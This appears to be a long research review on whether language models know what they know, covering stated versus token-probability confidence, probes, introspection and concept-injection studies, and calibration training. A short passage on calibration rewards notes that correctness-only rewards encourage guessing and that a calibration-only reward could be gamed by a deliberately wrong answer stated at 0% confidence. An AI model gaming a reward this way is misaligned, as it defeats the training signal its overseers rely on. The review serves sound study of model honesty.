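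These results cover technical questions that need reasoning as well as factual ones. Four models without written reasoning answered both kinds, and four reasoning models answered both kinds plus two harder sets. The median gap for ratings in words was 0.13 for the models without written reasoning and 0.16 for the reasoning models. The comparison with token probability is less useful for reasoning models. They have often settled on an answer by the time they write the final token, so that token's probability is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

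Stated confidence can still be about correctness despite a gap like this. If someone takes an umbrella whenever they think the chance of rain is above 50%, their forecast will predict the umbrella much better than it predicts the rain, even though it is a sincere forecast of rain.

Kumaran tried to separate these possibilities for the models without written reasoning. The method predicts each stated confidence from the probability-based one and keeps the remainder. If the probability suggests a rating of 70 and the model says 90, the remainder is +20. Kumaran then did the same in reverse. These are the median AUROCs across eight combinations of model and question set:

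| What remains of | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Stated confidence**, after removing what probability explains | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| **Probability-based confidence**, after removing what stated confidence explains | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The part of stated confidence that token probability can't explain helps predict what the model will do, but it adds almost no information about whether the answer is right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer more than the answer's correctness.

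The remainder in the table might be a separate readiness to commit, or it might be error in a genuine attempt to judge correctness. In the umbrella example, if the forecaster misreads the barometer, the mistake will affect both the forecast and the umbrella, but not the rain. Similarly, a model that wrongly takes an obscure answer to be correct will rate it highly and also stand by it. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate of correctness can still count as confidence, and these results don't show which explanation is right.

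### A wrong step in a calculation

A model working through several steps can also fail to report an error in an earlier one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with an earlier step already filled in, sometimes wrongly. The wrong number might be one too high or ten times too large. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without written reasoning.

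A probe distinguished the corrupted calculations from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. The models' replies showed almost no sign of the corruption, and the versions without written reasoning never hedged. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models mostly gave one of two extreme values, and the error rate was about the same at both. Goel and colleagues describe stated confidence here as a "binary plausibility filter" on the output rather than a graded judgement of the calculation.

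The probe couldn't predict which corrupted calculations would end in a wrong answer, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.53. Detecting an error in the prompt is evidently different from predicting that the model's own answer will be wrong. But this comparison rests on at most about 27 failures per model. Each model had 258 calculations spread over three conditions. A corrupted problem counted as a failure only if the model had solved the clean version, and the models solved 23% to 31% of those.

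It's also doubtful how much the models "knew". A probe reached an AUROC of about 0.91 using only the average of the input token vectors, before any layer had processed them. Much of the corruption was therefore detectable from the text itself, perhaps through unusual numbers or units. Later layers did seem to contain something more general, because probes trained on four kinds of error scored above 0.91 on a fifth kind that was absent from their training data. Even so, these results don't show that the models used this information.

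The data also don't establish that the model used a "plausibility filter". The two scores had similar error rates, which shows that the ratings were uninformative about accuracy. Showing that the model was checking plausibility would require evidence that it gave the low scores to less plausible answers. Stated confidence doesn't always collapse into two values, since Gemma 3 27B used the whole range of ratings on trivia questions.

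### A second opinion from the same source

When a language model evaluates its own answer, its verdict can differ from the answer's token probability, but the evaluation can't supply a fact that the model's weights don't contain. Similarly, two examiners who mark a paper independently will both accept the wrong date for a battle if both were taught that date.

When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. This evidence that stated confidence is a poor guide to truth is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that it comes from a separate, stored evaluation, because that evaluation can often be mistaken.

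A model can also lose information when it turns its evaluation into a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while probes on the same questions distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.8. The models had some usable information about whether their answers were right, but their stated confidence hardly reflected it.

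Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate their confidence ratings on factual questions. They chose cases where the model was confident in a wrong answer and became less confident when the right answer was substituted. They traced the difference to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, which act at the final token before the rating. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones.

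This fits a model that evaluates its answer early in the network and inflates its stated confidence late. It doesn't prove that the inflation starts in the late components, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the model preferred its own wrong answer to the correct one. A mistaken evaluation from earlier in the network would also have to reach the rating through those components.

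Newer and much larger models can have the same problem, at least on some tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of whether models can judge an author's age, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. It was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, which were more confident when wrong. Ratings depended more on which model gave them than on whether the answer was right, with average confidence ranging from about 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models.

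## Whether a model knows its own knowledge better than an outsider does

A person can feel their own hunger, while everyone else has to ask or go by how the person behaves. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as having privileged access to a fact when the model can reliably work it out because its internal states encode it, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't.

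Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a weaker definition of introspection. They accept a self-report as introspection if it reflects the model's internal activity at the time, even if an outsider could have reached the same conclusion. They reported that a model, after writing a sentence, could correctly identify its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its sampling is.

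Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models were no better at predicting their own temperature than other models' temperatures. A model that had written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever its real setting. They therefore argue that a self-report should count as introspection only if the model's method is more reliable than one an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

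The same problem arises when a model predicts its own success. Suppose it answers 50 questions about capital cities and gets 45 right, then answers 50 about obscure record labels and gets 10 right. If it had predicted success on every capital and failure on every label, 85 of its 100 predictions would have been correct, and its AUROC would have been 0.85. But anyone who knew that capitals are easier than record labels could have made the same predictions.

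### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* tests for privileged access by using other models as the outsiders. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. The researchers trained a probe to use a model's internal state at the end of a question to predict whether that model would answer correctly. They trained other probes to predict this from a different model's state after reading the same question. If Llama's states predict Llama's success better than Gemma's states do, they contain information particular to Llama.

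Across all the questions, the models' own states had no consistent advantage over outside states. On factual questions, only Gemma's own states beat the best outside states, by about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor for the other models, so they may just represent questions better.

The models also tended to succeed and fail on the same questions. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. If a probe could predict perfectly from Gemma's states whether Gemma would get a factual question right, its predictions would also be correct for Llama about 80% of the time. The researchers therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

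On these factual questions, a model's own states outperformed the best outside states in all nine combinations of model and question set. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the gap in AUROC was 0.015 to 0.034 in 11 of 12 combinations and zero in the other. Nine of the gaps were statistically significant.

The paper also describes the advantage as about 5%, meaning that a model's own states close about 5% of the distance between the best outside score and a perfect score. If a gap of 0.025 is 5% of that distance, the distance is 0.50, so the best outside score must have been 0.50. By the same arithmetic, the models' own states scored only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, averaged across layers. At the best layer, the gap reached 0.08.

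This test also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. Any sign in Gemma's states that Gemma is right is therefore misleading about Llama. Such a sign would still mean that Gemma's states contain information particular to Gemma, but the gap may overstate how much Llama's own states add.

The factual advantage first appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts. In maths, the researchers found no reliable advantage at any depth. On one set of school-level problems, the outside states often did better, though each pair of models differed on only 142 to 216 of those problems. Whether a model holds a fact depends partly on its own training, while a long calculation may be hard for every model.

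Even the factual signal mostly reflected the question's topic. When the researchers replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes still kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. For example, if guessing scores 0.50 and a probe scored 0.80 on the full questions, it would score 0.725 on the lists by keeping 75% of that advantage.

### Handing over a question and changing an answer

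Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on what they know about themselves. The models dated from early 2024 to August 2025 and included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3. Ackerman adapted two games from research on animals instead of asking the models how confident they were, because they could have learned plausible replies from their training text.

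The Delegate Game first tested each model on a set of science or factual questions. The model then saw a teammate's results on similar questions. For each question after that, it could answer or hand over to the teammate, and the goal was for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that knows what it knows should hand over the questions it got wrong in the first test.

A model might also hand over questions that merely look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's topic, length and share of non-letter characters, and for human ratings of difficulty where these existed. For some models, the analysis also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

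After the controls, many models still tended to hand over the questions they had got wrong, but the correlation was weak, never above 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. How evenly a model had spread its probability over the options in the first test predicted its choices better, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model.

Several models also misjudged difficulty, handing over more of the factual questions with numerical answers although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another.

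Even the weak effect may not be privileged access. *Masked by Consensus* found that a model's success on a question can be predicted about as well from another model's reading of the question as from its own, and simple controls like length and topic account for only part of the information in that other model's reading. A stricter test would control for whether similar models got the question right.

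Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman shows the model a question from the first test again, without its earlier answer, then tells it that the earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one. If the model can tell which answer it would choose, it should pick another.

Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". The score compares the two rates of change:

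score = (rate when told the answer was wrong − rate when told it was lost) / (1 − rate when told it was lost)

If a model changed 30% of its answers in the "lost" version and 58% in the "wrong" version, it would score 0.28/0.70, or 0.4. A perfect score is 1, and the best models scored about 0.5.

A model could also score above zero by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that none of these strategies could explain on either set of questions. When models changed their answer, they often switched to their second choice. An interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, found that four models did this 44% to 73% of the time, compared with about 33% for a random choice among the other three options.

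But a model could do this without knowing anything about itself. If it is told that the earlier answer was wrong, it could rule out the option that looks most plausible and take the next one. That would also work fairly well if the wrong answer had come from a similar model. Asking GPT-4o to avoid GPT-4.1's earlier answers would show how much its success depends on the earlier answers being its own.

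Different models did well in the two games. Ackerman compares this to the tip-of-the-tongue state.

### Predicting one's own output

The strongest evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict features of their own replies. For example, a model might continue "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask the model what the second character of its reply to that text would be. The correct answer is "i".

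Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour until the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of it. The researchers then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested how well both predicted the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

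In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies from Claude. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out the start of its reply internally, then uses it to identify the feature it was asked to predict. If so, predicting an answer and producing it largely share a mechanism. This would also explain why the models couldn't predict features of long replies, such as the name of a story's main character. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

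In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured which sentence each model assigned a higher probability, and asked it which was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of language, its judgements should match its own probabilities more closely than they match another model's.

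Some of the models were trained in the same way from different random starting points. Their judgements matched their own probabilities no better than they matched each other's, and the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which word should come next, also found that models had no advantage in judging themselves.

Two differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song, Mahowald and Hu used no extra training. Binder and colleagues also compared models that weren't closely related. If a model predicts another model's behavior by working out what it would do itself, it will do best when the two are similar. Llama may therefore predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does simply because GPT-4o behaves differently.

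The grammar test also has a weakness, because it asked the models about English rather than about their own probabilities. Even a perfect judge of English would disagree with a model's probabilities wherever they favoured ungrammatical sentences. The result shows that a model's grammatical judgements aren't a reliable report of its probabilities, but the model might report them better if asked about them directly.

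Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). But they compared each model with the others as a group, and didn't use nearly identical models to control for similarity.

### Injected concepts

Researchers can also give a model an internal state that no outsider could infer from the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this by steering Claude models with vectors for particular concepts:

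1. Compute a steering vector for a concept, such as writing in capital letters.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into it.
3. Add the vector and ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed. When given the vector for capital letters, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought about loudness or shouting. It did so at the start of its reply, before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

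Models may detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. When it named a wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time.

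Some of the correct names may not have come from introspection either. Steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to say "bread" whatever the question. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, the model named the concept much less often.

Steering also made the models more willing to agree with odd claims. At one of the best settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at the best layers, it reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these false claims, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain those reports.

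Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept vector. Some features promote "No" as the default reply, and the vector activates other features in earlier layers that suppress this default. A similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppresses the default refusal to answer when the model recognises a name. Naming the injected concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

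The ability to detect injections came from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Part of post-training also seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed Gemma's direction for refusing requests, detection at one injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

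But an injection may be easy to detect because it is unusual. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical internal state. Early in training, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (11%). By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time.

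These experiments show that a model can have some privileged access to its internal states. They don't show that it can use this access to check whether it knows a fact. The internal sign of knowing a fact would be much subtler than a vector four times the normal length.

### When reports and decisions share components

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) followed a model as it learned fictional people's preferences and later became able to report them. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 of these people. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. The training showed the model only which machine to choose, not how much weight Samsa gave each feature. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to state those weights.

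After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it reported correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included such reports. The learned preferences had also moved about five or six layers earlier, perhaps to where existing mechanisms for describing things could access them.

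The researchers then measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately, and 0.08 in 32 models that chose equally well but reported badly. A model can therefore use information to make choices before it can describe that information, and its descriptions seem to improve as the two tasks share more components.

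This result concerns preferences the researchers had just taught the model, and it may not extend to facts from its original training. For those facts, *Masked by Consensus* suggests that a knowledge signal can predict quite well whether a model will answer correctly, while containing little information that another model couldn't provide. Such a signal could still be useful, just as a new doctor can refer patients with rare diseases to a specialist without knowing much about the gaps in their own knowledge. But it would help least with an easy fact that this model lacks.

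## What the separation means for methods of self-assessment

A company that runs a chatbot needs to know which answers to check before anyone relies on them. Researchers have tried at least six ways of getting that information from the model itself. Each measures something slightly different, and the differences matter most when a model's output doesn't reflect the answers it holds.

### P(True) and P(IK)

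Two of these measures, which have already appeared in several experiments, come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when a researcher asks whether a proposed answer is correct. Because the prompt contains the whole answer, the model can detect a mistake that it couldn't detect while choosing the first token. Kadavath and colleagues found that including several of the model's own samples in the prompt also improves its assessment of short answers. For example, if the proposed answer to "Who was the third president of the United States?" is "James Monroe", the model can compare it with two samples that say "Thomas Jefferson".

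P(True) misses an error when the same model that made it also judges it correct. Models of every size were better at classifying smaller models' answers as right or wrong than at classifying their own. This is only weak evidence of the problem, since smaller models' mistakes may be more obvious.

P(IK) is a prediction, made before the model answers, of how often its sampled answers will be right. Teplica and colleagues read it with a probe, while Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to give it, using 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated questions the model could usually answer from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864.

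Despite its name, P(IK) predicts how often the model's sampled answers will be correct. If a model knows an answer that never turns up in the samples, the training target is zero, as if it had never learned the fact. P(IK) can also be high when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers at random will be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75 even if it can't tell a composite number from a prime.

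P(IK) also transferred unevenly. When trained on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.687 on programming and 0.606 on story completion, where it gave low scores to almost everything. Adding those tasks to the training data raised its AUROC to 0.881 on programming and 0.853 on story completion.

### Confidence, agreement, probability and probes

Stated confidence is the easiest measure to get, because it takes only one extra line in the prompt. It can catch errors that rechecking the answer would reveal, but it misses errors that the model would defend, as Kumaran's work on commitment would suggest.

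*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely stated confidence matches accuracy in two models that reason in writing before they answer. Qwen3-14B got 73% of questions right on TriviaQA, a standard trivia test, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.178. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, it got 7% right and its ECE was 0.661, so its average stated confidence was probably around 70%.

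Sample agreement measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. If eight out of ten answers are "Paris", the score is 0.8. This method catches guesses that change between attempts, but not a wrong answer the model gives every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the greedy answer and 15 random samples all have the same wrong meaning, which makes agreement among the samples perfect.

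Token probability requires no extra text. It can show when two answers are about equally likely, but it also falls when the model splits its probability between two wordings of one answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". It is also harder to interpret after written reasoning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens after the reasoning. On their main test, this average ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any other measure (AUROC 0.72), but it was badly calibrated (ECE 0.36).

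Xi and colleagues also trained a probe, which they applied between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.015 on TriviaQA and 0.075 on SimpleQA, far lower than that of stated confidence.

This probe mostly detected which questions Qwen could answer, so its score was much more a knowledge signal than a measure of whether a particular answer was right. On TriviaQA its AUROC was 0.948 over all answers, but only 0.743 when ranking right and wrong answers to the same question. Over four sets of questions, its same-question AUROC was 0.650, compared with 0.637 for sample agreement. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score was therefore about as accurate as taking a majority vote.

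### Two wrong answers and six methods

The Volvo B58 question is a good test of these methods because Gemma 2 9B ranked "Volvo Buses" first by one internal measure but never said it. The example of an invented answer comes from Xi and colleagues, who asked Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow, but Qwen said York. Nobody tested whether Qwen holds "Glasgow", so the table assumes that it doesn't. The numbers in the table are measured results, and the cells without numbers illustrate what each method would probably do.

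| Method | Held but unsaid: "BMW" | Invented: "York" |
|---|---|---|
| **P(True)** | Misses the error: 0.98 for both "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" | Probably high, because York is a plausible city |
| **P(IK)** | Low if well trained, because the samples are wrong | Low if well trained, for the same reason |
| **Stated confidence** | Probably high | Misses the error: 85 out of 100 |
| **Sample agreement** | Probably high for "BMW" | High if the model keeps saying York, low if the city varies |
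| **Token probability** | Misses the error: 0.76 for "BMW", almost 0 for "Volvo Buses" | Probably close to 1 after written reasoning |
| **Probe** | Catches the error: at most 0.07 for a wrong answer, 0.47 for "Volvo Buses" | Mostly misses the error: 0.67 |

The probe for the Volvo question scored candidate answers that researchers supplied, while the probe for the City of Culture question estimated whether the answer the model was about to give would be right.

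A model can answer wrongly because it fails to retrieve something it learned or because it never learned it. P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, could flag both errors without distinguishing them, and the same is true of any score that only predicts whether the answer will be right. Both answers deserve a low score, but the errors need different remedies. To tell them apart, someone has to supply the right answer, a passage or a cue and see how the model responds.

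### What rescaling can fix

A model can rank its answers well by how likely they are to be right and still state the wrong probabilities. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model built to forecast news events. One question was which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model usually had some news articles to work from. It reasoned in writing, named an answer and stated the probability that the answer was right. The prompt included an explicit scoring rule that penalises overconfidence.

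The researchers collected ten forecasts for each of 302 questions and trained a probe on the model's states during its reasoning. The probe and the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. The stated probabilities were nearly right below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time.

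Anyone with a record of past forecasts could correct this without seeing inside the model. Suppose there are 100 forecasts at each of those two levels:

| Stated | Right | Wrong | Corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **0.93** | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| **0.75** | 44 | 56 | 0.44 |

The gaps are 0.23 and 0.31, so the ECE for these 200 forecasts is 0.27. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 brings the ECE to zero. The AUROC, counting ties as half, stays at 0.63 because the forecasts in the top row still have the higher number.

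A correction like this can remove calibration error from almost any score, even a useless one. For example, a forecaster who is right 37% of the time and always says 37% is perfectly calibrated. The correction is worthwhile here because the equal AUROCs suggest that the corrected numbers would be about as informative as the probe's. This is an inference, since Sarfati and colleagues don't report the result of rescaling the stated forecasts. Two scores with equal AUROCs can still rank the forecasts differently, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

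They describe the overconfidence as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge. That seems right, but the failure is narrow, because the model's words preserved the order of the forecasts and got only the scale wrong. This error resembles the misplaced threshold in Villuri and colleagues' logic test.

Kadavath and colleagues found an even simpler correction for a model trained on human feedback. Its probabilities on multiple-choice tests were much too extreme, and dividing all the logits by 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three tests. For example, if the logits of two options differ by 5, the division lowers the probability of the likelier one from 0.993 to 0.881.

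Rescaling cannot fix a poor ranking. On one set of Al Jazeera questions, the stated forecasts had an AUROC of only 0.587, so rescaling would have moved most of them towards the average. With another model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe ranked forecasts clearly better than the stated numbers did (0.783 against 0.691), a gap that no rescaling of those numbers could close. The probe's advantage remained when the researchers removed replies that had already given a probability in the reasoning.

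In a test on competition maths, rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an expected calibration error of 0.125 against 0.143. But the probe was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative.

### Teaching a model to state a probe's estimate

Rescaling fitted to one set of questions also may not work on another. Xi and colleagues fitted a correction on TriviaQA that reduced Qwen's expected calibration error (ECE) on that dataset from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other sets of factual questions, where Qwen got only 26% right on average, the ECE was 0.274 after the same correction.

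They therefore tried to change what the model says in the first place, using a method called self-distillation:

1. The model answers each training question 20 times, reasoning in writing and stating a confidence from 1 to 100.
2. A probe estimates the chance that each answer is right.
3. The researchers overwrite the stated number with the probe's estimate, in the reasoning as well as the final line. A second model rejects replies whose wording no longer fits the number.
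4. They train the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the edited replies.

In the City of Culture reply, 85 became 66 and "York" stayed as it was. The finished model states its own confidence, so nobody needs the probe or the internal states once training is over. (Steering can also shift stated confidence, but it requires access to those states for every answer.)

These are the calibration errors of the stated numbers. In the last column, every reply to a question got the average of the probe's estimates for that question:

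| Model and questions | Before | Rescaled | Trained on estimates for each answer | Trained on averages for each question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA** | 0.178 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| **Qwen3-14B, other sets** | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| **Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA** | 0.247 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| **Ministral-3-8B, other sets** | 0.634 | 0.316 | 0.140 | 0.089 |

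Rescaling did about as well as training on TriviaQA but much worse on the other sets, where training also improved the ranking, which rescaling can't do. Training with the estimates for each answer raised Qwen's AUROC on those sets from 0.715 to 0.783. The estimates were essential, because the same training with the original numbers left Qwen's ECE at 0.522.

It is less clear that the trained model reports on its own internal state. It may instead have learned from the wording of a question how high the probe's estimate would usually be. Xi and colleagues have some evidence that training on the probe's estimates in particular matters. They trained another model on the actual share of right answers among the samples, which measures more accurately how well the original model does on each question. That model was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.227 on the other sets. In their view, this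 is because the probe's estimates contain only variation that the model's states encode, which another copy of the model can learn, while the actual shares also contain variation that it can only memorise.

Two further results fit that explanation. Models trained on the probe's estimates reproduced their training numbers more closely. When the researchers kept the probe's ranking but replaced its estimates with the values of the actual shares, they recovered about 70% of the improvement outside TriviaQA. But a smoother, simpler target would probably be easier to learn for many reasons, and the researchers accept that their evidence doesn't prove the explanation.

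The last column of the table suggests that the model learns to state a knowledge signal close to P(IK), rather than a verdict on the answer it has just given. Averaging removes any difference between a right and a wrong answer to the same question, yet it improved calibration on the other sets. Such a signal helps much less with confident misconceptions than with obscure questions. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, confidence from every source stayed between 0.65 and 0.89 before and after training.

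It also matters which numbers the training changes. ConfTuner, an earlier method, adjusts only the final confidence score. In some replies, a model trained this way also stated its confidence while reasoning, and in 28% of those the two numbers differed by more than 20 points. In one typical reply, the model put its confidence at "maybe around 60%" and then gave a final score of 20. With self-distillation, the numbers differed this much in 0.1% of such replies.

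### Training on repeated samples

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* aimed to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence as a percentage after a single answer. The target percentages came from sampled answers instead of a probe. For each of 2,000 trivia questions, the study sampled ten answers from the model and converted the number of correct ones into a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

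The researcher preregistered the plan, including a stopping rule. The plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't train on wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target confidence of 95%, and the model learned to say 95%. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the result was a failure under the registered rule.

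The researcher then restored the other 893 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. In a control run with the targets shuffled between questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned more than a format. The 0.774 result is exploratory, because the researcher changed the plan after seeing the first result fail.

The new confidence scores were also crude, since the model gave only 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it gave 5% and 77% of the time when it gave 95%. Rescaling could replace the two scores with 22% and 77%, but it couldn't add any levels in between. Most of the training targets had been at one extreme or the other, because the model's ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong on 85% of the questions.

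Training also changed the answers. Accuracy on new trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the better AUROC could partly reflect answers that were easier to judge. Accuracy also fell with the filter, to 49.6%.

The study's title can mislead readers about what the model learned from. Ordinary sample agreement measures how often the samples match each other, so ten identical mistakes would score high. These targets instead count how many samples are right, which requires an answer key, so ten samples could predict whether an answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.999. Even after training, the model's words conveyed less than its states had before training, when the best probe reached 0.837.

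### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Models that reason in writing usually learn by reinforcement, which means that they try many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages guessing just as Kalai and colleagues' exam does. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for misplaced confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

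reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

which is highest when q equals p. A model with a 60% chance of being right expects 0.36 if it says 60% and 0.20 if it says 100%. At the best q, the expected reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone wouldn't have this property, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% is perfectly calibrated.

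When Qwen2.5 7B was trained with the usual reward on questions that combine facts from several paragraphs, its ECE was 0.37 and its accuracy 63.0%. With the new reward, its ECE was 0.03 and its accuracy 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.46 with the usual reward and 0.21 with the new one, compared with 0.40 before training. Instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty helped a little, but the reward mattered far more. The model trained with the usual reward still had an ECE of 0.34 when it wrote such an analysis, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 without one.

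The training questions may have taught the model a fairly specific skill, which is to lower its confidence when the prompt is missing text. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. Noticing a missing paragraph is different from noticing that a fact is missing from the weights. Results on questions without paragraphs were mixed, with an ECE of 0.06 on TriviaQA and 0.34 on SimpleQA.

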